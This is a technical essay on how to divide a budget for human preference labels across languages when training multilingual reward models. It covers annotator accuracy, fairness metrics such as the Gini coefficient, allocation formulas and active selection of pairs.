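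The comparison assumes that every pair has one right answer, that annotators are equally accurate on all pairs, and that new pairs are free and as informative as the old ones. Outside English, new pairs are often not free. A developer can generate English prompts and answers for almost nothing, but may have to pay a native speaker to write realistic prompts in Swahili. Suppose each judgment costs $1 and each new pair costs $2 to prepare. Then $1,000 buys 333 pairs with one judgment each, worth up to 83 perfect labels, or 200 pairs with three judgments each, worth up to 95. At these accuracies, three annotators per pair are better than one once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a single judgment.

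*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reached a similar conclusion for image classification. It proved, under certain assumptions, that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times if the annotators are accurate enough. Experiments with simulated and real annotators supported this when unlabelled images were free.

Their method also finds unreliable annotators even when each pair is labelled only once. It trains a model on all the labels, then estimates each annotator's accuracy by how often their labels match the model's predictions, which it assumes are correct. It then gives less weight to labels from inaccurate annotators and trains again. This suits a language with three annotators who each label thousands of pairs, because the estimate needs many labels from each person. It would work badly for a language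 like Santali, where reward models have done no better than chance, because the model's predictions would be too poor to identify the good annotators.

Giving annotators clearer choices is a cheaper way to improve labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyzed a mathematical model in which annotators make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality. In this model, making the variance in answer quality five times as large raised annotators' accuracy from 73% to 84%, about as much as replacing one annotator with a majority vote of three. However, a reward model may already rank such pairs correctly, in which case training on the labels would improve it little.

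A developer who already has repeated judgments should use the disagreements between annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) used an English dataset with four judgments per pair and treated agreement among annotators as a sign that one answer was much better. This matched the benchmark accuracy of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. The saving wouldn't justify buying four judgments for every pair, but the method adds no annotation cost if the judgments already exist. Disagreement can also mean that speakers want different things, and in that case a majority vote hides the difference.

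For most budgets, a sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and give a small random sample to a second annotator. If both annotators are right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If two Swahili annotators agree on 62.5% of 300 pairs, each is right about 75% of the time, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If two Polish annotators agree on 82%, each is right about 90% of the time. One Polish judgment would then carry up to 2.6 times as much information as one Swahili judgment, so a developer who compared only prices would overestimate the value of the Swahili labels.

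## Computing how many labels each language should get

The number of labels a developer should buy in each language depends on their price, their accuracy and the learning curve in that language. The developer also has to decide what counts as a good result, because different goals can lead to opposite allocations from the same measurements.

### Choosing what to maximize

The usual goal is a weighted average of accuracy over languages. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) makes the weights depend on the number of speakers, s_l, and an exponent τ between 0 and 1:

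w_l = s_l^τ / (s_1^τ + s_2^τ + … + s_L^τ)

Every speaker counts equally when τ = 1, and every language counts equally when τ = 0. The choice matters most for small languages. Breton has about 200,000 speakers and Igbo about 31 million, yet the same number of language models support each, according to *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026). A point of accuracy in Igbo counts 155 times as much as a point in Breton with τ = 1, and 12 times as much with τ = 0.5.

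An average can hide large differences between languages. For this reason, *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* also uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With the accuracies of L languages sorted from lowest to highest as y_1, …, y_L, it is

G = (1/L) × (L + 1 − 2 × [L y_1 + (L − 1) y_2 + … + 1 y_L] / [y_1 + y_2 + … + y_L])

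G is 0 when all languages are equally accurate and approaches 1 when one language has all the accuracy. A developer can instead ignore averages and try to raise the lowest accuracy.

The next table applies these goals to three made-up results for Hindi, Tamil and Santali. The speaker numbers come from the Indian study and are 691.6 million for Hindi, 76.6 million for Tamil and 7.7 million for Santali.

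| Accuracy in Hindi, Tamil, Santali (%) | Average over speakers | Average over languages | Gini coefficient | Lowest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90, 80, 60 | 88.7 | 76.7 | 0.087 | 60 |
| 86, 80, 66 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 0.057 | 66 |
| 65, 65, 65 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0 | 65 |

The speaker-weighted average is highest in the top row, while the average over languages and the lowest accuracy are both highest in the middle row. The Gini coefficient is best in the bottom row, even though accuracy is lower there for all three languages than in the middle row, so a developer should never minimize it alone. The Indian study adds the reduction in the Gini coefficient to the increase in the speaker-weighted average, with equal weight.

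The Gini coefficient is also awkward for pairwise accuracy because guessing scores 50%. If the developer counts only the accuracy above 50%, the middle row's coefficient rises from 0.057 to 0.163 for the same reward model.

### Why the worst language can take the whole budget

Allocating labels to raise the lowest accuracy can waste most of the budget. Measurements by Du and colleagues provide an example, though for decision models. On Qwen3.8, 8,000 Tamil items only brought the Tamil gap down to 11.9 points, the same as Swahili's gap with no Swahili items. A developer who always bought items for the worst language would therefore spend the first 8,000 on Tamil, even though the gain from additional Tamil items had fallen far below what the first Swahili items would bring.

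Buying more items wouldn't solve the problem. A few Swahili items would narrow Swahili's gap, and Tamil would again be the worst language. None of the data mixtures that Du and colleagues tried on Qwen3.8 brought Tamil's gap below about 12 points, so the developer would keep buying Tamil items for almost no improvement, while every other language got nothing.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) analyzes the same weakness mathematically and shows that a worst-case goal tends to focus on the group with the noisiest data, where errors are unavoidable. It proposes minimizing the largest regret, the difference between a group's error and the lowest error achievable for that group. In an example with one noise-free group and one noisy group, the ordinary worst-case method left a regret of 0.21 and the proposed method left 0.03.

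For Qwen3.8, a developer could use the smallest gap measured in each language as a rough estimate of what is achievable. After 2,000 Tamil items, the Tamil gap was 13.9 points, 2.0 above its smallest value of 11.9. With no Swahili items, the Swahili gap was 3.2 points above its smallest value of 8.7, so the next items would go to Swahili.

Regret can make a language with a poor base model look well served. A Tamil gap of 12 points has almost no regret on Qwen3.8, but Tamil users still get worse results, and switching to Gemma 4 would help them. It makes sense to use regret to decide which labels to buy and the full gap to decide whether to change the base model.

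### Languages that learn separately

The simplest calculation assumes that labels in a language improve accuracy only in that language. Suppose that n_l labels add a_l n_l^α points, where a_l measures how quickly the language improves and α is between 0 and 1, so that returns diminish. The developer wants to maximize the weighted total

w_1 a_1 n_1^α + w_2 a_2 n_2^α + … + w_L a_L n_L^α

without spending more than B. As with translated and manual data, the best allocation is the one where moving a dollar from one language to another no longer helps, so the marginal gain per dollar must be the same in every language. Call this common value λ:

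α w_l a_l n_l^(α−1) / c_l = λ

Solving for n_l gives

n_l = (α w_l a_l / (λ c_l))^(1/(1−α))

Since α and λ are the same for all languages, they affect only the total. The relative numbers of labels are

n_l proportional to (w_l a_l / c_l)^(1/(1−α))

The developer computes the right-hand side for each language and scales the results until they cost exactly B.

In a hypothetical example, three languages have equal weights and prices, α is 0.5, and the values of a_l are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. The exponent 1/(1 − α) is 2, so a language that improves twice as quickly gets four times as many labels. With 10,500 labels in total, the three languages get 500, 2,000 and 8,000.

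| | Language A (a = 0.02) | Language B (a = 0.04) | Language C (a = 0.08) | Total gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels under the formula | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 9.4 |
| Labels under equal shares | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 8.3 |

At the computed allocation, the next 100 labels would add about 0.04 points in any of the three languages. But language C gets 7.2 of the 9.4 points gained, and language A gets only 0.4. If the model is also least accurate in A, the allocation with the best average widens the gap between languages.

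Now suppose that labels in language C cost twice as much, and the budget still equals the price of 10,500 ordinary labels. Doubling the price has the same effect on the ratios as halving a_l, so the labels are now in the ratio 1 : 4 : 4. The developer buys about 808 labels in A and 3,231 each in B and C. The number of C labels falls by 60%, although C still takes 62% of the money. The total gain is 7.4 points, compared with 7.2 if the same money bought 2,625 labels in each language, so the formula's advantage has nearly disappeared.

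As in Ahuja and colleagues' formula, the first label is worth any price, so every language gets at least a few. This is unrealistic if transfer from English has already taught the reward model what the first labels would teach. The learning curve with a floor, G(n) = G_∞ + (G_0 − G_∞)(1 + n/k)^(−β), avoids the problem. Equalizing the marginal gain per dollar then gives

n_l = k_l × [(w_l β (G_0,l − G_∞,l) / (λ c_l k_l))^(1/(1+β)) − 1]

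or no labels at all if the result is negative. For example, let k be 1,000 and β be 0.5 in two languages with equal weights and prices. Labels can remove at most 7 points of gap in one and 2 points in the other. The first labels are worth 3.5 points per 1,000 in one language and 1.0 in the other, so the developer should buy about 1,300 labels in the language with more to gain before buying any in the other.

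### The shape of the curve matters more than it seems

Another way to describe the same learning process leads to a very different allocation. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modeled how much error remains instead of how much accuracy labels add. They studied groups of people or images rather than languages. With n_g training examples from group g and n examples in total, the error in that group is

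error_g = σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

The term with σ_g can shrink only with examples from the group itself. The term with τ_g (unrelated to the exponent τ above) shrinks with examples from any group, and δ_g is a floor. Rolf and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of examples, the lowest average error comes from shares proportional to

(w_g σ_g²)^(1/(1+p))

This has the same form as the rule for separate languages, with −p in place of α. But with p = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3 instead of 2, so a language with twice the weight gets only 1.6 times as many labels instead of four times as many. The difference is easiest to see with Hindi, Tamil and Santali, if the model learns all three equally quickly and the weights are proportional to the number of speakers.

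| Share of labels (%) | Hindi | Tamil | Santali |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to speakers | 89.1 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| If gains grow as √n | 98.8 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| If errors shrink as 1/√n | 78.1 | 18.0 | 3.9 |

With 10,000 labels, Santali would get one label in the middle row and about 390 in the bottom row. Both rows use the same goal and weights, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed curve. If gains grow as √n, Hindi keeps improving substantially however many labels the developer buys, but if errors shrink toward a floor, Hindi soon has little left to gain and the money is better spent on other languages.

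The second assumption is more realistic for large purchases, since accuracy can't exceed 100% and measured curves flatten. Rolf and colleagues proved that, under this assumption and with the same σ_g for every group, any group with no more than an average share of the population should get at least its population share of the data, even when the only goal is to improve average performance across the population. Allocating labels strictly by number of speakers therefore buys too few in small languages.

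Label noise can shift the two formulas' allocations in opposite directions. In the earlier example, annotators were right 75% of the time in Swahili and 90% in Polish, which made a Polish label up to 2.6 times as informative. Suppose the two languages are otherwise alike. If gains grow as √n, the developer should buy 2.6 times as many labels in Polish. If errors shrink as 1/√n, the developer should buy about 1.4 times as many in Swahili, because more error remains there to remove. A few measurements at small n may fit both curves, so the developer should compute the allocation under each before trusting either.

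The transfer term in the error model, τ_g² n^(−q), depends only on the total number of examples, so it doesn't affect how to divide them among languages. If every label taught all languages the same general skill equally well, the developer could ignore that skill when choosing each language's share. The skill would matter if labels differed in price, because buying more of the cheaper ones would increase the total.

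### When labels in one language help another

Transfer between languages is rarely so even. English labels may help Polish more than Polish labels help English, and this favors buying English.

Take two languages, A and B, with equal weights, equal prices and gains that grow as the square root of the number of labels. A label in A is worth t labels in B, but labels in B do nothing for A. If x is the share of the budget spent on A, the total gain is proportional to

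√x + √(1 − x + t x)

The expression under the second root counts the labels in B, 1 − x, plus what B receives from A, t x. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 / √x = (1 − t) / √(1 − (1 − t) x)

and squaring both sides and solving for x gives

x = 1 / ((1 − t)(2 − t))

| Value of a label in A for language B (t) | Share of labels in A | Share of labels in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
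| 0.1 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.38 or more | 100% | 0% |

Once t exceeds (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38, the formula allocates the whole budget to A. The threshold is much lower with more languages. If A helps nine other languages at the same rate, and none of them help A or one another, buying labels only in A is best once t exceeds about 0.08. This is the strongest mathematical case for spending the whole budget on English.

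However, the improvement is often small. At t = 0.3, the formula assigns 84% of the labels to A, but the total gain is only 3% larger than with equal shares.

The calculation also assumes that labels from A can replace labels in B completely. If B needs something that A can't teach, the conclusion that B should get nothing no longer follows. English preference pairs can teach a reward model to prefer correct mathematics, but they can't show it which Tamil sentence sounds natural. Suppose that one-fifth of B's possible gain depends only on labels in B, and the rest works as before. The total gain becomes

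√x + 0.2 √(1 − x) + 0.8 √(1 − x + t x)

At t = 0.5, the simpler formula would give A all the labels. With this change, B should get about 13.5% of them. Rolf and colleagues give a similar example in which two groups have the same relationship between inputs and outputs but different baseline values. Data from both groups help to estimate the shared relationship, but estimating a group's baseline requires data from that group.

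### Transfer fades as a language gets its own labels

The value of t also changes as the developer buys labels. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, measured this for news topics in 16 languages, most of them African. They trained a simple classifier on 25 to 800 labels in one language, with and without all the training data from the other 15. The table shows how many points adding the other languages raised F1 on average (F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 100).

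| Labels in the language itself | Gain from adding the other 15 languages (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 20 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 200 | 5 |
| 400 | 3 |
| 800 | 0.4 |

Adding the other languages' data to a language's full training set lowered the score in 9 of the 16 languages, with the largest drop, 5 points, in isiXhosa. For most languages, 25 of their own labels plus the other languages' data worked as well as 100 to 400 of their own labels alone, so the other data was worth roughly 75 to 375 labels. That data contained about 20,000 labels, so each one was worth less than 2% of a label in the language itself, far below the 38% in the two-language example.

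Individual pairs of languages differ widely from that average. For Nigerian Pidgin, training on the other data alone matched the score from training on all 1,060 Pidgin labels, mainly because the other data included English, from which Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary. When Vangala and colleagues trained on one language and tested on another, the typical pair achieved only 13% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common topic.

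Their classifier counted short sequences of letters and had no pretraining, so labels in one language could help another only through shared spelling, names and vocabulary. A reward model built on a multilingual base model should transfer much better between languages. Pretraining experiments have estimated transfer for many language pairs, but for predicting text rather than judging answers.

Even so, the results show how a developer of reward models could easily overestimate the value of new labels. Going from 100 to 400 Swahili labels raised the Swahili score by 21 points when the classifier had only Swahili data, but by 6 points when it also had the other languages. A learning curve measured on Swahili alone would therefore exaggerate the gain from new Swahili labels, in this case by a factor of 3.5. A developer who already owns a large English dataset should include it when measuring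 the Swahili curve.

### A greedy allocation for Indian languages

With many languages, computing the allocation one label at a time is easier than solving for it with a formula. The Indian study did this for finding names of people, places and organizations in text. Its base models were XLM-R, which covers about 100 languages, and MuRIL, which specializes in Indian ones. The team could buy labels in Bengali, English, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Urdu. They tested on ten target languages, these seven plus Gujarati, Punjabi and Telugu.

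For every combination of source language s and target language t, they fitted a curve to the score in t after training on x labels in s:

f(x) = a + b x^(−c)

The constants a, b and c differ across the 70 combinations, and b is negative, so the score rises with x. The algorithm then assigns labels one at a time, each to the source language where the curves predict the largest combined improvement in the speaker-weighted score and the Gini coefficient over all ten targets.

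This algorithm is greedy, so each step takes the largest immediate improvement and never undoes an earlier choice. It finds the best allocation if each additional label in a language helps less than the one before, all labels have the same price, and labels in one language don't affect the value of labels in another. If prices differ, the developer can divide each improvement by the label's price before comparing them.

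The team needed only seven training runs per base model to produce all 70 curves, because it trained each model once per source language and tested it on all the target languages every 320 examples. This shortcut made the curves less reliable. Each run went through its data twice, so repeated examples are counted as new in the later part of each curve. Some of the fitted curves are also impossible if taken literally. For MuRIL, the curve for training on Marathi and testing on Urdu levels off at 4.3, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

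The resulting allocation was nearly equal. With 1,000 labels and XLM-R, an equal split gives each language 143 labels, and the greedy algorithm assigned between 126 and 163. Weighting every speaker equally, rather than every language, raised Hindi's allocation only from 145 labels to 159, although Hindi accounts for about half of all speakers of the ten target languages.

This is probably because of how the algorithm uses the curves. The weights apply to target languages, but the developer buys labels in source languages. In the fitted curves, labels in any of the seven sources help Hindi, so a large weight on Hindi makes all seven more valuable. The algorithm also assumes that each source contributes independently. If the model has already learned to find names in Hindi text from Marathi labels, the algorithm still counts the full improvement that Urdu labels would bring on their own. It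 therefore estimates large gains from the first labels in each source, which pushes the allocation toward equal shares.

The speaker-weighted scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Labels and base model | English only | Hindi only | Equal shares | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, XLM-R | 54.0 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| 1,000, MuRIL | 60.4 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| 5,000, XLM-R | 59.4 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
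| 5,000, MuRIL | 65.4 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| 10,000, XLM-R | 59.0 | not tested | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| 10,000, MuRIL | 70.5 | not tested | 79.6 | 79.9 |

According to the study's text, the greedy method scored higher in five of the six cases, but the published scores show that it beat equal shares in only three, tied in one and lost in two. The scores never differed by more than 0.5 points, and the two allocations had identical Gini coefficients in every case.

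These Gini coefficients, 0.58 or 0.59, could hardly have differed because the study counted 23 languages and gave a score of zero to the 13 that had no test data. Even if accuracy had been equal across the other ten, the coefficient would have been 13/23, or 0.57. A developer who wants to know whether an allocation reduces inequality should compute the coefficient only over languages with test data.

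For XLM-R with 1,000 labels, putting them all in Hindi scored higher than both equal shares and the greedy allocation, partly because Hindi has a large weight in the score. This advantage was gone at 5,000 labels. With either base model, 1,000 labels spread over seven languages scored higher than 10,000 in English. English transferred poorly to Indian languages in these models, which are much older and weaker than current ones, so the gap could be smaller today.

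### How much a precise allocation is worth

Other experiments also support spreading labels over several languages, but they don't show that the exact shares matter much. *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems* reports how much equal shares helped a small multilingual model. Its scores for one and three languages are averages over different choices of languages.

| Allocation | Average F1 outside English | Best language minus worst (points) |
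| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,500 labels in one language | 72.3 | 17.1 |
| 1,500 in each of three languages | 74.5 | 18.6 |
| 500 in every language | 78.7 | 11.1 |

Languages lose little on average when labels are split equally. A language scored an average of only 1.2 points higher when it got all 4,500 labels than when it got 500 and the other languages got the rest. Telugu gained the most from having the whole budget, 4.7 points, while Bengali did 2.3 points worse. The first 500 labels seem to have provided most of the benefit, and labels in other languages made up part of the remainder.

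The experiment never tried giving more of the budget to languages that improved quickly or had more speakers, so it doesn't show that equal shares are best. Idris and colleagues did compare ways of dividing a budget among several African languages to train a model for another. With the same source languages, equal shares and shares proportional to similarity showed no significant difference. With only nine paired results per comparison, the tests could have missed a difference of several points.

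Their results also show that spreading labels across several source languages isn't always best. Using a single source usually did worse because it ran out of labelled text. In the one case where the source had enough, training on Hausa to judge sentiment in Swahili, it scored 55.3, while the strategies with several sources and the smaller budget scored 37.3 to 50.5.

Errors in estimating the curves can also outweigh the gains from a better allocation. Rolf and colleagues tested this on book reviews, using 2,500 reviews from each of two genres to fit curves and then computing the split that would minimize the larger of the two genres' errors. Across ten repetitions with different samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new purchase of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for a purchase of 40,000. The computed splits still did better on average than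 equal or population shares, without increasing the overall error. But a developer with only one sample couldn't know whether the recommended split was typical, so buying 5,000 labels and fitting the curves again would be safer than committing to 40,000 at once.

In the invented example with three languages, suppose the developer computes an allocation of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 labels but has the languages in the wrong order, so that the one with 8,000 labels is the slowest to improve and the one with 500 is the quickest. The next table compares this allocation with equal shares and with a compromise halfway between the two.

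| Labels | Total gain if the order is right | Total gain if the order is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500, 2,000, 8,000 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| 2,000, 2,750, 5,750 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| 3,500, 3,500, 3,500 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The computed allocation gains 1.1 points over equal shares if the order is right and loses 2.9 if it is reversed. If these were the only two possibilities, the developer would have to be more than 72% sure of the order for the computed allocation to beat equal shares on average. The halfway allocation keeps about 70% of the possible gain and cuts the possible loss to 1.1 points, so it is usually a better choice than the computed allocation when the estimates are noisy and come from a small pilot.

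## Letting the model choose what to label

A developer who computes an allocation from a small pilot commits most of the budget based on noisy estimates. Active learning lets the developer commit it in stages. The developer trains a reward model on a small seed set of labels, uses it to score a large pool of unlabelled pairs, pays people to label the pairs with the highest scores, and retrains the model. This cycle repeats until the budget runs out. If the pool contains pairs in every language, the developer doesn't have to set n_l in advance, because it is the number of pairs selected in language l. The greedy allocation from fitted curves also buys labels step by step, but without checking the curves' predictions against new results.

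### What makes a pair worth labelling

The simplest rule is to buy labels for pairs where the reward model's predicted probability p is closest to 0.5. A label changes the model in proportion to how surprising it is. If p is right, the expected size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.095 when p is 0.95, so a label on a toss-up should change the model about five times as much as a label on a near-certain pair.

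But a probability of 0.5 can have two causes. The reward model may not have learned which of two Swahili greetings is more polite, in which case a label would help. Or Swahili speakers may be evenly split between a short answer and a long one, in which case 50% is already the right prediction and more labels would add nothing. Such splits are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted annotators' disagreements into ten categories and found that most came from underspecified tasks or differences in taste about style. A developer who always buys labels for the pairs closest to 0.5 could spend much of the budget on questions that have no single answer.

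Training several reward models on the same data helps to separate the two causes. If model k gives probability p_k and the average is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of p_k

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The average on the right estimates how much people disagree, and the variance estimates the uncertainty due to gaps in what the models have learned. If three models all give 0.5 for one pair, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another, the total is 0.25 for both pairs. But the variance is 0 for the first and 0.107 for the second, so the second is the better one to label.

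This works less well in practice than in theory. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used the variance to choose which pairs of summaries to label and found no significant improvement from active learning. Even on artificial data with a known amount of noise, the estimates of the models' epistemic uncertainty were poor. Reward models built on the same base model may also share its gaps. In a language the base model handles poorly, their scores could be similar but wrong.

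### How much active selection adds to a shared model

The clearest comparison across languages comes from labelling tasks other than preference annotation. In *On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models*, Moniz, Patra and Gormley (2022) trained mBERT to classify product reviews as positive or negative, find names in text, and analyze the grammar of sentences. Each task covered four or five languages.

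They used the same total budget to train either a separate model for each language, on an equal share of the labels, or one shared model on all the languages. For both, they compared buying labels for random items with buying labels for the items on which the model was least confident, over three rounds after the seed set. In the review task, the seed set and each round had only 300 labels.

| Average over languages and rounds | Separate models, random | Separate models, active | Shared model, random | Shared model, active |
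| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying reviews (accuracy, %) | 67.7 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Finding names (F1) | 75.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Analyzing grammar (share of links correct, %) | 78.0 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 79.7 |

Sharing produced most of the gain on reviews and names. It raised accuracy on reviews by 6.1 points, and active selection then added 0.2. On names, sharing added 4.0 points and active selection another 1.4. On grammar, sharing alone didn't help, but active selection added 1.9 points.

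These averages understate the benefit of active selection because they include the seed round, before the model had selected anything. In the final round of the names task, active selection raised the shared model's average F1 by 2.3 points. Sharing one model across languages had already raised the average by 3.3 points, mostly through gains in the weaker languages. With sharing, German rose from 68.9 to 75.5, while English barely changed. Reward-model developers would normally train one shared model anyway, so only the smaller gain from active selection is left to pursue.

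The mix of languages also changed between rounds without anyone setting shares. In the names task, the model at first selected more English than random selection would have. Later rounds favored Spanish and German, the languages furthest below the scores they could reach with all the available data. By the end, every language was below its full-data score by about the same percentage. This is close to the goal of equalizing regret, and it required no fitted curves.

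However, mBERT had plenty of pretraining text in all these languages. In *DeMuX*, Khanuja, Gowriraj and colleagues (2023) tested some languages in which models are weaker. They collected 10,000 labels in five rounds from a pool that excluded the target languages. They warned that the items the model is most uncertain about may come from languages unlike the target and teach it little about the target language. One of their methods therefore finds the pool items that the model represents most like unlabelled text in the target language, and selects the ones it is most uncertain about for labelling.

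In the names task with XLM-R, this method beat equal shares by 2.4 points when the target was French, 1.6 for Turkish and 1.8 for Urdu. For a group of about a dozen weak languages, it chose items to label in other languages and scored 62.3, slightly below equal shares at 62.8. Training on labels in the weak languages scored much higher, at 73.7.

In *Active Learning for Multilingual Semantic Parser* (Li and Haffari, 2023), choosing the examples with the lowest confidence consistently gave worse results than choosing at random. The examples were English questions for people to translate into German, Thai and Greek, to train a model that turns questions into database queries. The best method chose questions with varied structures and vocabulary. With 32% of the questions translated, accuracy was within 5 points of the accuracy with all of them translated.

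### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Active selection directs enough money to weak languages only if the model's confidence falls there as much as its accuracy does. Du and colleagues found that, in 25 decision models, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower in 13 languages than in English, but confidence averaged only 1.8 points lower. The table also shows the results when a developer accepts only answers above a confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English.

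| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6 |
| Average of 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6 |

In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was worst on particular tasks, such as Swahili safety questions, where confidence fell 11.6 points less than accuracy.

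These results suggest that a developer who used uncertainty scores to allocate labels would buy too few in the languages where a model is worst, although Du and colleagues didn't test this. If a model's accuracy and confidence are both 90% in English and fall in Swahili by the amounts in the table, it makes 73% more errors in Swahili, but its average doubt (100% minus its confidence) is only 39% higher. Buying labels in proportion to doubt would shift money toward Swahili, but by too little to match the difference in errors.

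Reward models can also be confidently wrong. In the Bodo example about hotwiring a car, the Skywork model's scores imply a 77% probability that the unsafe answer is better. Choosing the pairs nearest 50% for labeling would miss this one, even though its label would be very useful for correcting the model.

### Correcting confidence in each language

A developer can correct overconfidence by dividing score differences in language l by a constant T_l, called the temperature:

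p = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / T_l)

A temperature above 1 moves every probability closer to 50%. With a temperature of 3, the 77% in the Bodo example would become 60%. To set T_l, the developer holds back some labelled pairs from training and finds the value that makes their labels most probable.

Du and colleagues did the equivalent for decision models with 500 labelled items per language, and the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. Using the English temperature everywhere overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident in other languages. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, no single temperature helped. Fewer labels may be enough for some purposes. When the team instead set a separate acceptance threshold for each language, aiming for 95% accuracy, they reached 93.7% with 50 items, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

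Two hundred labels in each of ten languages would still use 20% of a 10,000-label budget. Temperature also changes only how a language's pairs rank against those in other languages. Dividing every Tamil score difference by the same number leaves the Tamil pairs in the same order, so the same ones would be labeled first. That order is also less reliable than in English. Given one correct and one wrong answer chosen at random, the decision models gave higher confidence to the correct one 89.5% of the time in English and 85.3% in Tamil.

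The developer can use the held-back labels to measure the model's error rate in each language directly, then divide money between languages based on those rates. If the correction works, the error rate on the held-back pairs roughly equals the model's average doubt in that language. The developer can then use confidence scores to choose pairs within each language.

Minimum quotas protect against mistakes in either measurement, because each language gets a fixed number of labels in every round and only the rest of the budget depends on the scores. *ALTO* (2026), a project to label text about online gender-based violence, went further and chose separate batches for Arabic, French and Swahili. The final totals were nearly equal, at 954, 1,026 and 1,042 items.

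*ALTO* chose its first batches for variety and added uncertainty as a criterion later. This order makes sense because uncertainty estimates from a model trained on 50 labels are likely to be unreliable. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) similarly found in image classification experiments that variety worked better for small budgets and uncertainty for large ones.

### Methods for choosing preference pairs

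With preference data, a developer chooses both the prompt and the two answers to compare. For a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, r = v · h, one label provides this much information about the weights v:

p(1 − p) × (h₁ − h₂)(h₁ − h₂)ᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both answers are equally likely to be preferred, but the rest of the formula is close to zero if the answers have nearly the same representation. Labeling two almost identical Tamil answers would teach the model almost nothing, even though p would be near 50%. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) connects the choice of preference pairs to this kind of calculation, which statisticians have long used to design experiments. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) still favors near-ties, and gives a guarantee on how many labels its method needs.

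Some methods choose pairs without a reward model. *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) introduced AEPO, which generates up to 128 answers to a prompt and selects two to label. It looks for two answers that differ from each other but resemble the rest of the set, since that resemblance tends to indicate quality. Jinnai and Honda labelled the pairs with a reward model instead of human annotators, then trained language models on them with DPO. On general instructions, the model trained on AEPO's pairs had a 60.3% win rate over the original, compared with 57.1% for one trained on random pairs. On harmlessness prompts, the rates were 71.6% and 68.3%. On helpfulness prompts, AEPO showed no clear gain.

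Another approach looks for pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated answers with 30 language models and compared rules for choosing which two to label. A language model provided the labels. Their DeltaUCB method picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality, given the uncertainty in the predicted scores. The table shows gains over the untrained starting model. Differences below 2 points for reward models, or 0.8 for language models, could be noise.

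| Pairs chosen | Gain in reward model score (points) | Gain in language model score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| For greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| To find the best answers (Double Thompson Sampling) | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| For largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs did not clearly beat random selection for reward models, and it did worse than random selection for language models. Pairs with large differences did better, probably because their labels are less noisy. For language models, 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat 60,000 random ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset. A developer training a reward model should therefore expect to save about a third of the labels.

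Even that may be optimistic. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly generated new answers with the model they were training, selected pairs by uncertainty and predicted difference in quality, and had other models label them. Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selecting pairs this way did prevent some severe losses of general ability in Gemma-2B, the most fragile model they tested. They attribute random selection's strong performance to how much modern models have already learned in pretraining. If so, active selection might help more in languages with little pretraining text, but they didn't test this.

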